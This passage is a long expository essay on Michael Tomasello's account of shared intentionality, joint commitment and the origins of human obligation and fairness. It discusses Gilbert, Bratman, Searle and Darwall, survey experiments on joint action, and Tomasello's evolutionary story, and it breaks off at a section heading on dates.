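# Shared intentionality and joint commitment as sources of human obligation, fairness and values

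## What shared intentionality is and what it is meant to explain

Shared intentionality is the capacity to share goals, attention and plans with other people as a "we". Philosophers began to analyse it closely around 1990, starting from everyday cases such as painting a house together. Since the early 2000s the psychologist Michael Tomasello, who studies young children and great apes, has used it to explain why people feel that they owe things to one another and care whether things are divided fairly.

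In a simple version of an experiment that Tomasello (2020) discusses in *The moral psychology of obligation*, two three-year-olds pull together on a board to bring some sweets within reach. By chance, three sweets land in front of one child and one in front of the other. The child with one sweet says, "I only have one," and her partner gives her another, so they have two each.

The unlucky child only states a count. Her partner can see the sweets too, so she tells him nothing new. Her words are a complaint only if both children already assume they should have received equal shares, and that assumption needs explaining. Tomasello thinks they assume it because they got the sweets by pulling together. Explaining what he means by "together" requires some terms.

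### Intentionality, joint attention and common ground

In philosophy, "intentionality" means the power of mental states to be about something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* compares the mind to a bow whose arrows can point at different targets. Beliefs, hopes, fears and loves all have intentionality, and an intention to do something is only one of the many states that have it. The target may be a goal, a thing or a person, and it need not exist, since people can admire Sherlock Holmes. The child at the board has intentionality when she sees the sweets, wants them, and believes that pulling will bring them closer. But this intentionality isn't yet shared, even if the child next to her sees the same sweets and wants them just as much.

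In *Shared intentionality*, Tomasello and Carpenter (2007) reserve the term "joint attention" for cases in which two people attend to the same thing and know together that they are doing so. A child who follows her partner's eyes to a sweet learns where it is, but he may never notice that she looked. In joint attention, he notices, and she knows that he does. When three sweets land on one side of the board and one on the other, both children see it and each knows that the other has seen it, so the child with three can't act as though no one had noticed the difference.

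Common ground is what partners both know and know that they both know. Suppose two children each know that a board takes two people to move, but each thinks the other hasn't realised. Each will expect the other to wander off or try to move it alone, even though they have the same information about the board.

Tomasello and Carpenter illustrate common ground with an adult pointing at an opaque bucket. If he points out of the blue, an infant can't tell whether he means the colour, the material or whatever is inside. If the two of them are in the middle of a hiding game, the same gesture means that the toy is in the bucket, and infants of fourteen months understand this. The meaning of "I only have one" also depends on common ground. It expresses a grievance when one child says it to another after they have pulled the board in together, but between two strangers with separate bags of sweets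 it would be a remark, or at most a hint.

People who act with shared intentionality have a joint goal. According to Tomasello's (2025) short encyclopedia entry *Shared Intentionality*, each must have the goal that they act together, and both must know in common ground that they share it. When a child and her partner pull in a board with sweets on it, her goal is that the two of them bring the sweets in together. A child who wanted only the sweets would be satisfied if an adult pushed the board across, but a child with the joint goal would miss out on doing it with her partner. Within the activity, each partner has a role and a perspective of their own, and a reason to tell the other whatever will help. Since either may be tempted to drop out, they may begin by making a joint commitment together, which can be as slight as "Want to?" and "Sure".

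Shared intentionality is the general term for what Tomasello calls joint and collective intentionality. Joint intentionality involves particular partners sharing a particular activity, as these two children do. In collective intentionality, the "we" is a whole cultural group, including members who have never met. For example, people who accept certain pieces of paper as money are doing something together in the collective sense.

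In *Understanding and sharing intentions* (2005), Tomasello and four colleagues proposed that shared intentionality is the crucial difference between human cognition and that of other species. On this view, a set of abilities for sharing mental states makes human cooperation possible, and no other animal has it. Many researchers reject one part of this claim or the other. Persson, Sauciuc and colleagues reported in *Exploring shared intentionality* (2023), their introduction to a collection of papers on the subject, that critics of the standard view dominated the submissions, though responses to an open call may not represent the field. Some of these critics deny that cooperation needs any special ability to share mental states, others deny that the ability is unique to humans, and several object that the theory relies too heavily on Western concepts and Western children. Researchers also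 disagree about what exactly partners share.

### Walking side by side and walking together

You can't tell whether people are acting together just by watching their movements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* retells an example of this from the philosopher John Searle. People are scattered about a park when it starts to rain, and each of them runs to a shelter in the middle. In a second scene, the same people make the same movements as dancers in an outdoor performance. Films of the two scenes could be identical, but only the dancers are doing something together. Searle concluded that the difference lies in what they intend. Each dancer runs because "we" are performing the piece, while each person caught in the rain just runs for shelter.

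Margaret Gilbert, also a philosopher, looks for the difference in what people may demand of each other. In Gilbert's *Walking Together* (1990), a woman named Sue Jones is out on a walk when a man in a black cloak falls in beside her. They aren't walking together yet, and Gilbert adds conditions one at a time to see when they would be. It isn't enough that Sue recognises the man as Jack Smith and each would like the other's company, if neither knows this about the other. Gilbert thinks it still isn't enough if the two wishes are completely out in the open between them, or even if Jack announces, "My goal right now is to go on walking in your company," and Sue says the same back.

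Gilbert tests whether Jack and Sue are walking together by considering what happens when Jack draws ahead. If they are, Sue can call out that he will have to slow down, and both will understand that she is entitled to say so. If they merely have matching goals, Jack is being foolish, because he is losing the company he wants. Sue may also think him inconsiderate, but she has no standing to rebuke him, because nothing has passed between them to give her that standing. A brief exchange would be enough, such as Jack asking whether she would mind if he joined her and Sue saying that she would like some company. From then on, each owes it to the other to pay some attention to the distance between them.

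Gilbert explains the change by a joint commitment that binds both walkers at once. Michael Bratman, the other philosopher Tomasello draws on most for his idea of acting together, builds shared activity out of ordinary individual intentions that fit together in the right way. If the children at the board are like two people who happen to walk side by side, one has had good luck and the other bad, and the unlucky child has nobody to complain to, but if they pulled together, she has a partner who may have to answer her complaint.

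The child is asking for more than Sue is, however. Sue wants Jack to do his part in the walk, while the child wants an equal share of what the pulling produced. A partner could do his part faithfully and then keep the larger share. Tomasello includes both demands in the joint commitment. In his encyclopedia entry, partners may rebuke each other for playing a role badly and also for dividing the proceeds unfairly. The example of the walk doesn't support the claim about division. For that, he needs a further premise, that partners come to see each other as equals who deserve the same.

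### What needs explaining about obligation

Tomasello regards the sense of obligation as a peculiar motive that psychologists have mostly neglected. He identifies two features that any explanation must cover.

One feature of obligation that shared intentionality is meant to explain is its force. People feel obligation as a demand that can go against their own wishes, as in "I don't want to, but I have to." Tomasello calls most basic motives carrots, because they draw a person towards something attractive, but he calls obligation a stick. A child lucky enough to get three sweets may want to keep them all and still feel that he has to give one up. If he keeps them, he may feel guilty.

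Pressure alone doesn't make an obligation, because a man who gives his wallet to a robber also has to do something he doesn't want to do. But he feels no guilt if he keeps the wallet, and the robber has no grounds for resentment. Tomasello's other feature, social structure, sets obligation apart. Obligations typically go with promises and agreements. When someone breaks one, the injured party protests, and the offender answers with an apology, an excuse or a justification. A child who says "Sorry" accepts the blame, one who says "I didn't see that you only had one" tries to escape it, and one who says "I did all the pulling" denies that there was any wrong. But a child who gives any of these answers in earnest has accepted that his partner was owed one, which no one would say of the robber. A bystander can also judge that someone has an obligation when the person himself doesn't think so,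 which would make no sense if an obligation were only a feeling of pressure.

Being obligated to do something is also different from it being the best thing to do, all things considered. In Tomasello's example, keeping a promise would blow up the world. He writes that he should break the promise, but that he still owes it to the other person to say he is breaking it.

Both features have exceptions. Buchtel, in a commentary on Tomasello's article, pointed out that people in some East Asian cultures commonly take joy in meeting their obligations. So "I don't want to, but I have to" describes only the occasions when obligation is easiest to tell apart from other motives. Most people would also say that they are obliged not to hit a stranger, though they have made no agreement with the stranger. Tomasello writes only that obligation is "prototypically" bound up with agreements, and much depends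 on whether he can extend his account from the prototype to cases like this one.

Older explanations cover the two features only in part. The lucky child might hand over the sweet out of sympathy, but then it would be a gift, and his partner would have no grounds for complaint if he kept it. In the eighteenth century, David Hume saw that sympathy for individuals could not account for justice. He traced justice to a convention in which each person leaves other people's property alone on condition that they leave his alone, and he thought everyone approves of this rule because society runs better with it. Tomasello credits Hume with seeing that justice depends on a certain kind of social interaction, but objects that approving of a rule is a spectator's attitude, which does not easily explain the feeling of owing something to somebody. More recent philosophers, above all Stephen Darwall, start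 instead from the demands that people make on each other and the resentment they feel when others ignore them. Tomasello accepts most of this and tries to explain it. He asks why human beings care that someone is blaming them, how a child becomes able to make such demands and answer them, and what a person has understood when he accepts a complaint as legitimate.

### Where obligation came from, what people value, and what they ought to value

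Tomasello's questions are about psychology and its history, and they are easily confused with two other kinds. In the example of the children at the board, a question of his kind is how children come to feel drawn towards equal shares, both through the evolution of the species and in their own first years. A second kind of question is whether people in fact care about equal shares, how much, and with whom. A third is whether the lucky child ought to hand over the sweet.

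Explaining how sharing evolved doesn't settle what people value when they share. Even if human ancestors who shared unfairly lost their partners and went hungry, it doesn't follow that a child who gives up a sweet does so to keep a partner. He may simply want the other child to have as many sweets as he has.

The facts about what people value also do not settle what they ought to value. Tomasello argues that the sense of obligation operates only within a person's moral community, and he asks whether anyone would feel obliged to invading Martians. He may well be right about the feeling, but people who feel they owe nothing to outsiders can still be mistaken. Tomasello himself describes the line groups draw between themselves and "barbarians" as sometimes pernicious.

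The word "legitimate" is the one most likely to cause confusion here. On Tomasello's account, a person feels an obligation only if he accepts the other's claim as legitimate. This describes the person's psychology, and it would be equally true of someone who accepted a claim he should have rejected. Two other commentators, Killen and Dahl, objected that morality often means holding to one's own ideals against the group, and that the individual judges whether a norm deserves acceptance. Tomasello replied that people must in some sense freely assent to their moral decisions, which leaves open what would make the assent correct.

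Contractualism, in the broad sense given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism*, is the family of moral theories on which right and wrong depend on what people agree to or could agree to. T. M. Scanlon, the best-known contractualist of recent decades, asks which principles nobody could reasonably reject. No discovery about what early humans accepted from one another can answer that question by itself, so even if the sense of obligation grew out of small agreements between partners, that would not necessarily support his theory.

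Tomasello explains obligation by how it arose. In his account, human ancestors came to depend on partners for food and evolved the ability to form a "we" with a partner, with one goal, a role for each, and standards that applied to whoever filled the role. Such partners come to see each other as equals, and each accepts being judged on behalf of the "we". If one falls short, the other may protest for them both, and the one at fault accepts the protest because he helped set up the arrangement he has broken. In time he makes the same demand on himself before anyone else does. The obligation feels coercive because he stands to lose his identity as a good partner, in his own eyes as well as in other people's. Later in human evolution, and later in each childhood, people extend the same attitude beyond partners to their whole cultural group and its norms.

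## Philosophical analysis: what a joint commitment is and whether it obligates

Tomasello's explanation depends on the idea that two people can form a "we". He borrows this idea from philosophers who agree that walking together differs from walking side by side, but disagree about whether acting together obligates people to each other.

### How a joint commitment binds

*A Simple Theory of Acting Together*, Gilbert's prize lecture from a debate with Bratman, describes José and Marta walking to the bank together. If José stops dead halfway, Marta may rebuke him, but a passer-by is not obviously in a position to. If José says he's going home, Marta may well feel that he should have got her agreement first.

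Two people form a joint commitment when each openly expresses readiness to be committed together, and both know that each has done so. People can also agree in the same way that one of them will decide for everyone, and that person's decisions then commit them all.

The result is a single commitment that binds both people. In Gilbert's phrase, they are committed to endorse a goal "as a body", meaning roughly that their actions and words together should resemble those of one person who has that goal. If they are giving a room a single coat of paint and one has just painted a wall, the other shouldn't paint it again. Each has a part to play only because of the joint commitment.

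Someone who decides on his own to walk to the bank can change his mind on a whim, but José and Marta have to end their commitment together because it belongs to both of them. If José stops walking on his own, even for excellent reasons, he breaks the commitment rather than cancelling it. Partners can also agree on looser terms from the start. In Gilbert's example, Patty runs into Fred on Fifth Avenue and they walk together "as long as that suits them both", so Patty may stop whenever she likes.

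This shows that José is bound, but not that he owes Marta anything, which Gilbert treats as a separate claim. In her usage, José has an obligation to Marta if Marta has the standing to demand that he act. Gilbert thinks Marta has that standing because she and José together laid down what they ought to do, so if he stops and she demands that he act, she is demanding something that is in a sense her own. Having the standing to make a demand doesn't always make it right to do so. If a gentle question would get José moving, Marta should probably try that first.

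Gilbert accepts the odd consequence that two people can have a joint goal that neither has individually. Marta may secretly plan to start a quarrel halfway so that they give up on the bank, and José may plan to complain about his knee for the same purpose. Gilbert thinks that getting to the bank is still their goal until they call it off. Tomasello can't accept this as it stands, because on his definition partners have a joint goal only if each has the goal that they act together.

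### Wicked aims and threats

If two burglars are breaking into a house and one walks off, the other has the standing to demand that he come back, just as Marta has with José, because both burglars settled what each was to do. The plan is wicked, so he shouldn't make the demand and his partner shouldn't give in to it, but he still has the standing to make it. Gilbert concludes that obligations of joint commitment seem to have nothing to do with morality, unless one understands morality very broadly. They are reasons that a person's own wishes can't outweigh, though moral reasons can. She leaves open whether people also have a moral duty to keep their joint commitments.

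Gilbert holds that agreements made under threat also obligate the people who make them. Her conditions require people to express readiness, but not to do so freely, and a frightened person can still express it. Suppose a robber doesn't take a man's wallet but makes him agree to bring money the next day. On Gilbert's account the man owes the robber the money, even if morally he may stay at home or call the police. Many people will think this shows that her conditions leave something out. Gilbert can answer that they are taking "owes" in a moral sense, while she means only that the two men made an agreement that neither can cancel alone.

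That answer protects Gilbert's theory but makes it less useful to Tomasello, because the robber's victim probably wouldn't feel guilty about staying at home. If Tomasello builds on her notion, he has to add something that distinguishes the child who keeps too many sweets from the man who doesn't pay the robber.

### Acting together without owing anything

Bratman thinks that people can act together without any such commitment. Roughly, two people share an intention to paint a house when each intends that they paint it, using detailed plans that fit together. Each must also adjust to what the other intends and does, and all of this must be common knowledge between them. Their plans don't fit if one is set on painting the whole house red and the other on painting it blue. In one of Bratman's examples, two men each intend that they go to New York together, but each plans to throw the other into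 the boot of his car. They don't share an intention, because neither intends to fit his plans with the other's.

All of these conditions concern what individuals intend and know, and none of them includes an obligation. Bratman starts with how one person plans. Someone who intends to paint a house has to work out how to do it and avoid conflicting plans. When his plan includes another person's plans, the same requirements lead him to coordinate with that person. Partners usually have obligations to each other as well, because they usually rely on each other or give each other assurances, and ordinary moral principles apply to letting down someone who relies on you. Bratman thinks partners who do neither can share an intention without owing each other anything.

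Searle thinks that what makes an action joint is a state of mind in each person. Gomez-Lavin and Rachar, in *Normativity in joint action* (2019), retell his example of a man who sees a stranger trying to start a car by pushing it and begins pushing too, without a word. According to Searle, the man is pushing only as part of "our" pushing. Searle calls this state of mind a we-intention and, unlike Bratman, doesn't try to build it out of ordinary intentions. But each person could have a we-intention even if he were mistaken about the other person, so it is hard to see how a we-intention alone could give the stranger any claim on the man. In his later work, Searle agrees with those who think people can act together without obligations.

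### What people say when asked

Gilbert and Bratman each defend their view with examples they find clear. Bratman imagines two people who spot each other on Fifth Avenue at 65th Street and walk along chatting until one of them leaves at 59th Street. He thinks it would be strained to insist that either needed the other's permission to leave. Gilbert imagines Heinrich, out on a walk with Andrea, who claps his hand to his forehead, says "Oh no!" and hurries away. She thinks that Andrea, even if she isn't sorry to see him go, will understand that something was wrong with the way he left.

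Gomez-Lavin and Rachar tested such cases on American adults, who read short stories online and answered questions on scales from 0 to 6. In the first of their six surveys, 153 participants each read one version of a story in which Will's car has broken down. A passer-by named Alexander either walks past, pushes for a few seconds and leaves without a word, or offers to help, pushes for many minutes and then leaves without a word. The median rating of Alexander's obligation to tell Will he was leaving was 0 when he had walked past, 4 when he had pushed briefly and 3.5 when he had pushed for longer. Participants' views on whether he had an obligation to help Will at all didn't differ between the versions, so the duty to say something seems to come from the pushing itself. A survey of 171 people about Bratman's walk down Fifth Avenue had a similar result.

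People were less sure about rebukes. Among 160 readers of the Fifth Avenue story, the median rating of the right to "call out" the one who left was 0 when the two had walked in parallel and 1 when they had spotted each other and chatted. In the car story, participants did not find it reliably more acceptable for Will to call out "Hey, where are you going?" after the long push than after no push. Gomez-Lavin and Rachar suggest that Will has the standing to rebuke Alexander but would be ungrateful to use it. That may be right about the car story, but it doesn't apply to the Fifth Avenue story, in which neither walker was doing the other a favour.

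They also asked 101 people about a theft. Two men are breaking into a cash machine at night when the one holding the bag walks off. The median rating of his obligation to tell his partner was 5, compared with 0 for a stranger who leaves while a faulty machine is spraying out notes. This goes against Bratman, who thinks that a robber who tries to hold his partner to the plan is bluffing. But in a survey of 326 people, Gomez-Lavin and Rachar (2024), in *Collective Action, Morality and Friendship*, added an honest version in which two people plan to return the spilled money to the bank. The thief's obligation was again rated 5, but the honest partner's was rated 2, which wasn't reliably higher than the 1 for an honest stranger. They suggest that immoral settings may make obligations between partners more salient. I would put at least as much weight on the stakes, since a burglar whose partner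 disappears may end up in prison, though the experiment doesn't isolate their effect.

A duty to give notice is much weaker than the obligation Gilbert describes, since she thinks José needs Marta's agreement to leave without fault. Gomez-Lavin and Rachar (2021), in *Why We Need a New Normativism about Collective Action*, therefore asked 214 people whether a walker who leaves his companion has to seek permission. The median was 0 when the two had walked and chatted briefly, 1 when they had also laughed and kept pace with each other, and 3 when they had promised to walk together. In a second experiment, with 192 people and only the brief walk, the median was 5 for giving notice and 1 for seeking permission. On these figures, a walker should tell his companion before he leaves but does not need the companion's permission.

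Löhr (2022), in *Recent Experimental Philosophy on Joint Action*, objected, among other things, that these surveys asked whether the walker "should" give notice but whether he "has to" seek permission, which sounds stricter. Gomez-Lavin and Rachar (2023), in *Response to Löhr*, put the permission question to 101 new people, using "should" in the two cases where the wording mattered, the brief walk and the promise. The median for the brief walk was still close to 0. Löhr also doubts that a duty counts as an obligation if a person can dissolve it just by announcing that he is leaving. Gomez-Lavin and Rachar reply that someone might owe it to his partner not to leave her in difficulty, and that a timely warning could be enough to meet this obligation.

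A better defence for Gilbert than the wording is that the walkers on Fifth Avenue are like Patty and Fred, who understood from the start that either could leave. She would then expect people to see no need for permission. But if she can explain every such case by a background understanding, examples of this kind can't count against her view or do much to support it.

Michael and Butterfill (2022), in *Intuitions about Joint Commitment*, tested Gilbert's claim that partners can keep a joint goal after both have privately given it up. In their first experiment, 92 people read about Ned and Olive climbing a hill. In one version the two are climbing to the top as they planned, in another each has secretly decided to stop halfway, and in a third they have no joint plan and are climbing separately. In every version Olive tells a friend, "Our intention is to hike to the top of the hill." Participants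 rated their agreement that this was accurate on a five-point scale. The average was 4.56 when the pair meant to go on, 2.43 when both had secretly given up, and 2.86 when they were climbing separately. Gilbert's account implies that the first two figures should be about the same. Bratman thinks that the shared intention is gone once Ned has changed his mind, and most of the participants seem to have agreed with him.

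A second experiment, with 91 people and the plainer sentence "We will walk to the top of the hill," had much the same result. In a third, 63 people read about two tennis players who had agreed to play five sets. They rated "We are playing a 5-set match" about as accurate when both players had secretly decided to stop early as when they hadn't, as Gilbert would expect, but they rated the players who had decided to stop as less committed. Secretly giving up didn't change how far people thought the partners had an obligation to finish in any of the experiments. People also thought the couple who had planned the climb had no more of an obligation to reach the top than the separate climbers did. Michael and Butterfill suspect that "obligation" sounded too strong for a casual hike. They also point out that both partners had given up in their stories, so Gilbert could still be right that one partner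 can't cancel the goal alone.

Results like these matter more for Gilbert than for Bratman. She holds that people who share an intention understand that they have obligations to each other, so her theory is partly a claim about what ordinary people understand. Bratman bases his theory on what plans do, so it could be right even if it conflicts somewhat with common usage. The results are a problem for Tomasello because people agree on too little. They mostly accept that a partner should say he is leaving, but Tomasello holds that partners also owe each other a proper performance and a fair division.

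### Whether standing can come from an agreement

Darwall thinks people can make demands on each other without having agreed to anything. Suppose one man is standing on another's foot. The second man can say that it hurts and hope the first cares about pain, as a bystander could also do for him. Or he can tell the first man to get off, claiming the authority to demand this and treating the first man as answerable to him. Darwall calls the position from which people make and answer such claims the second-person standpoint.

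To take up the second-person standpoint, as Tomasello summarises Darwall, a person must be able to feel attitudes such as blame, imagine himself in someone else's place, judge which demands are warranted, and hold himself to them. Pets and young infants can't do this. People who can must also recognise one another as having the ability to a roughly equal degree. Darwall thinks that having this ability is both necessary and sufficient for moral obligation, so the obligation to the man with the sore foot doesn't depend on an agreement.

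Anyone who accepts this can object that explaining obligation by agreements is circular. When Jack asks to join Sue's walk and she says yes, he gives her a claim on him. If he made the same proposal to her dog, he would owe the dog nothing, even if it seemed to agree. On Darwall's view, Sue is different because she already had the authority to accept or refuse, and could have told Jack to leave her alone. The agreement can explain why she may tell him to slow down, but not why she has the standing to make claims on anyone at all. If people got that standing only from agreements, the first agreement could not have bound anyone.

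Gilbert can answer that Sue doesn't need authority over Jack beforehand, because she gets it by making the commitment with him. Before she can agree to anything, Sue does need to be able to understand his proposal, express her readiness, and know that he knows she has expressed it. If Gilbert is right that burglars can make demands on each other, that supports this answer, since nobody thinks their demands rest on a moral entitlement.

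The answer depends on whether making a commitment together is enough to give each party the authority to enforce it. A defender of Darwall can accept that José and Marta made the commitment together and that neither can cancel it alone, but still say that Marta's part in making it counts only because she already had authority as a person. Gilbert finds it intuitive that making it together is enough, but people who share Darwall's starting point won't. Her view also faces a difficulty if, as she suspects, joint commitment is the only source of directed obligations. In that case, the man with the sore foot can't claim, in her sense, that the stranger owes it to him to move unless the two already have a joint commitment.

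Tomasello tries to avoid having either the bond between people or their second-personal agency come first. He holds that collaborating and depending on each other produces both through the same process. As a historical account, that isn't circular. A child may grumble when her partner wanders off and find that he comes back, and the next time he may grumble at her. After many such episodes, both may come to treat the grumbling as a complaint that deserves an answer. Languages and their speakers must have developed together in a similar way, since neither could have come first.

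Such a history wouldn't answer Darwall's question of what makes a demand valid, but Tomasello is only trying to explain how people came to accept demands as valid. He still has to explain how a grumble that was only a nuisance became a complaint the partner accepts as fair. On this point he writes that partners have put their fates in each other's hands "and so hold one another responsible". Most of his argument depends on this inference from dependence to responsibility. Depending on a partner gives someone a reason to want the partner to behave well, and perhaps to make trouble when he doesn't, but it doesn't yet explain why the partner should think the trouble deserved. If Tomasello assumes that the earliest partners already held each other responsible, he has assumed what he set out to explain.

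### Which of these theories Tomasello needs

Tomasello cites Bratman, Gilbert and Searle together for his idea of shared intentionality, and Darwall for his picture of obligation. His description of a joint goal is close to Bratman's. But if he relied on Bratman alone, the obligations of joint commitment would have to come from ordinary moral principles about reliance and assurance, and part of his aim is to explain why people accept such principles. Searle's account of we-intentions doesn't explain where the obligations come from either.

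Tomasello needs a bond like Gilbert's to support the claim that partners owe each other something. *Tomasello on “we” and the sense of obligation* (2020), a commentary on his article, reads him as saying that obligation comes from the kind of collaboration that involves joint commitment. The commentary also raises an issue about two versions of what Tomasello calls pressure from "we". Two kinds of pressure are easy to confuse here. A person who has planned a walk with a friend may feel that he ought to stick to the plan, much as he would with a plan of his own, and Bratman's account can explain that. He may also feel that he owes it to his friend, and only this second feeling is what Tomasello means by a sense of obligation.

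Gilbert's bond doesn't make partners equals, though, since they could be jointly committed to an unfair division. Tomasello takes the idea of mutual respect between equals from Darwall, who treats it as something people must already have to hold each other accountable. Tomasello needs both the bond and the respect, and he needs his own reason to think that working together produces them, which has to come from evidence about how people and their ancestors collaborated.

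### A sense of commitment that asks less of children

Gilbert's conditions include common knowledge, which is demanding for a small child. Michael, Sebanz and Knoblich (2016), in *The Sense of Commitment*, doubt that very young children understand commitments of this kind. Three-year-olds do protest more when a partner breaks off after an explicit commitment. But in a study they cite, children aged five to ten heard about a boy who failed to meet a girl at the swimming pool, and only the oldest group, averaging nine and a half, thought him naughtier if he had agreed to come than if he had not.

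They therefore describe something simpler, which needs only two conditions. One person wants an outcome or is working towards it, and a second person's contribution is crucial to it. The first senses that the second is committed to the extent that she expects his contribution because of these two conditions. The second senses that he is committed to the extent that his belief that she expects it motivates him. Suppose Carla is running for a lift as the doors close, and Victor is inside next to the button. She may feel that he is committed to holding the door, and he may feel it too, although they have agreed to nothing. One of them may also feel it when the other doesn't.

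This sense of commitment comes in degrees, whereas a strict commitment either exists or doesn't. Michael and colleagues adapt an example of Gilbert's in which two factory workers, Polly and Pam, always smoke together in the afternoon break, until one day Polly doesn't turn up. Polly will probably feel more need to explain herself if they have been doing this for two years than for two weeks. She may feel it even more strongly if Pam has stopped bringing a lighter because Polly always has one, or if Pam has to climb five flights of stairs to meet her.

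This would give Tomasello an easier place to start. A three-year-old could keep pulling at the board because her partner is counting on her, without any idea of a promise or a right. But people can have this sense of commitment when nobody owes anybody anything. In another example from Michael and colleagues, Sam picks up a ball while tidying the living room, his dog runs over, and Sam may now feel obliged to play. The dog expects a game, but it can't accept an excuse or release him from a commitment. Michael and colleagues accept this because they want to know what moves people to act as if committed, including people who would deny that they had any obligation. Tomasello needs children to hold a partner accountable for leaving, not just to stay with a partner who is counting on them or look unhappy when he leaves.

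## Evolutionary reconstruction: from foraging partners to moral communities

Tomasello argues that partners' bond and their respect for each other originated in the way human ancestors got their food. He gives the history at length in *A Natural History of Human Morality* (2016) and condenses it into eight pages in *Precís of a natural history of human morality* (2018).

Tomasello's account starts with the last ancestor that humans shared with chimpanzees and bonobos, about six million years ago. He assumes that it lived much as those apes do now. It had sympathy for kin and for "friends", who were mostly allies in fights, but when a group found food, each animal scrambled to feed itself.

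### The argument in order

In the first step, human ancestors come to depend on particular partners.

1. Soon after the genus *Homo* appeared, about 2 million years ago, the climate became cooler and drier. Ground-living monkeys such as baboons spread and outcompeted early humans for much of their food. Early humans turned to scavenging carcasses and then to foraging together, until they could not survive any other way.
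2. Anyone who worked badly with others, or who hogged the food, failed to find partners and starved. This is partner choice. Since everyone was both judging and facing judgement, people began to care what others thought of them as partners.
3. Early humans also tried to improve the partners they had, which is partner control. Other animals do this by punishing. Early humans protested, and so gave a partner the chance to mend his ways before they left him.
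4. Partners who often hunted together came to know, in common ground, how each part of the job had to go. In an antelope hunt the chaser must do one thing and the spearer another, whoever they happen to be. These role ideals were the first shared norms.
5. Each partner could see that he might have been the chaser and the other the spearer, that the same standards would have applied, and that the hunt needed them both. Tomasello calls this self-other equivalence.
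6. Partners therefore came to regard each other as equally deserving of respect and of the meat. Someone who had only stood and watched deserved none.
7. To reduce the risk of a bad partnership, they made joint commitments to live up to their role ideals and divide the food fairly. Each accepted, at least implicitly, that he would deserve blame if he broke the commitment. A partner who did so joined in blaming himself, and this became guilt. Tomasello writes the attitude as "we > me".

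In the second step, people come to depend on a whole cultural group.

8. Human populations grew, split into bands that still belonged to one tribe, and competed with other tribes. People now had to tell a stranger from their own tribe from an outsider. They went by how the stranger talked, prepared food and so on, which made it dangerous not to conform.
9. The group came to see its whole way of life as one big collaboration. Any member could protest on the group's behalf when another broke a social norm. Some practices hardened into institutions: a leader became a chief, who could declare war but had to consult the elders first.
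10. The norms applied to anyone who would be "one of us", and people thought of outsiders as hardly persons at all. They therefore felt that the norms were simply right. Someone who broke a norm had to justify himself by values the group shared or risk losing his identity as a member.

Tomasello thinks people today have all of these attitudes, layered on top of the old sympathy for kin and friends. In a burning shelter, a man saves his child or spouse first, without deliberating. Next he saves the firefighter working beside him, and then everyone else impartially.

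Partner control is closer to obligation than partner choice is. In partner choice, a hunter can leave a lazy partner, who may never find out why. If the hunter tries partner control by protesting instead, the two have to work out together what the partner should have done. Tomasello suggests that Hume was mainly describing partner choice and Darwall partner control.

But the protest carries an implied threat to leave, and a frightened partner could give in without agreeing that he had done wrong. Rotella, Sparks and Barclay, in a commentary on the 2020 article, proposed that people feel obligation whenever failing to act would have bad social consequences. Tomasello replied that this doesn't explain why anyone would apologise or feel guilty, because fear of what "they" will think doesn't make their complaint legitimate. Guilt supports Tomasello's reply better than apologies do, because someone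 who only feared losing his partner would still have good reason to apologise, but it is harder to see why he would feel guilty about a failure that nobody had noticed.

### From interchangeable roles to equal shares

The weakest step in the argument is from self-other equivalence to equal deserving. It goes from a fact about hunting, that either hunter could chase or spear, to a norm about dividing meat, that they deserve equal shares. In his 2018 summary, Tomasello takes this step in a single sentence, saying that because both partners were necessary and their roles were interchangeable, they were equally deserving.

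Suppose the hunters have a rule that whoever throws the spear takes two-thirds of the meat. The rule is impartial because it applies to either hunter. Yet their shares are unequal, even though both can fill both roles and neither can succeed alone. The shares would even out only if the hunters took turns. Needing each other doesn't guarantee equal shares either. A hunter who will want the same partner next week has a reason to keep him fed, but a quarter of the meat might be enough for that.

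In his response to the commentaries, Tomasello borrows from the philosopher Thomas Nagel the idea that a person can see himself as only one individual among many. Tomasello calls this a "cognitive, not motivational" basis for equal deserving. A hunter may want more than half the meat, and may even take it, but can't think he deserves it, because he and his partner are the same in every important respect. If so, neither hunter deserves more than the other, but this would also be true if neither deserved anything and the meat went to whoever grabbed it.

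To conclude that they should share the meat equally, the hunters must also believe that people can deserve meat, and that they deserve it for taking part in the hunt. If they thought that strength, age or hunger counted, a strong, old or hungry partner could claim more, even if the roles were interchangeable. They must also believe that people who are alike in the respects that count should get the same. Equal shares then follow, at least when both hunters have done the same amount. But these added beliefs are norms too, so the hunters' understanding of their roles can't be the source of all their norms.

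Tomasello has to explain how human ancestors came to hold these beliefs, though he doesn't have to justify them. In *A Natural History of Human Morality* he mentions two pressures that could have helped produce them. Partners had to keep free riders away from the food, which would have taught them to connect getting a share with taking part. Being able to choose partners also gave everyone bargaining power, since a chaser offered a quarter of the food could look for a partner who offered half.

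However, leverage is equal only when both sides have equally good alternatives, and the best spearer in the area could demand more. Sinnott-Armstrong's commentary similarly pointed out that many obligations hold between people of unequal power, such as employers and employees, and that the stronger party can shape a norm in its own favour. Tomasello answered that the weaker party still has some obligation to uphold a norm the two have created. But that obligation applies to unfair norms too, so it doesn't explain why partners would want a fair one.

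Leverage also explains why partners would settle for equal shares, but not why they would think those shares were deserved. Natural selection might have produced that attitude directly. People who cared about fairness for its own sake would have shared fairly even when cheating looked safe, and so would have kept their partners. This fits Tomasello's comparison with sex, which evolved because it leads to offspring, though people mostly want it for other reasons. But this account gives interchangeable roles little importance, since selection could have produced a preference for equal shares in hunters who never thought about swapping roles. An experiment could test whether seeing the roles as interchangeable matters. If it does, partners who have swapped roles should divide the proceeds more equally than partners who worked just as hard in fixed roles.

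Tomasello's premises fit a more modest conclusion better. He says that fairness is about being treated as an equal rather than getting the same amount, and that people who agree to roll a die will accept unequal results. Partners who see each other as equivalent might then insist only that nobody takes more without a reason that would hold for either of them. They would fall back on equal shares when neither has such a reason.

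### Norms that nobody alive has made

The second step must also explain why people accept norms they did not make. Two hunters accept each other's complaints partly because they made the arrangement themselves, but members of a tribe inherit most of their norms. Tomasello answers that a person who identifies with the group comes to regard himself as "a kind of co-author" of its norms. In his example, an imaginary people called the Erewhonians think that "we" Erewhonians, going back to the ancestors, created these norms for the good of everyone who would be one of us.

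People do talk this way about their countries and religions. But a young Erewhonian has not agreed to anything, and Tomasello concedes in his summary that individuals had no choice but to conform. The young Erewhonian is bound because he belongs to the group and would lose part of himself if he left it. Tomasello takes this idea from the philosopher Christine Korsgaard, who thinks that an obligation is always a reaction to the threat of losing one's identity. It may explain loyalty to a group well, but it differs from the explanation Tomasello gives for obligations between partners, and calling group norms a scaled-up version of joint commitment hides the difference.

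### The dates

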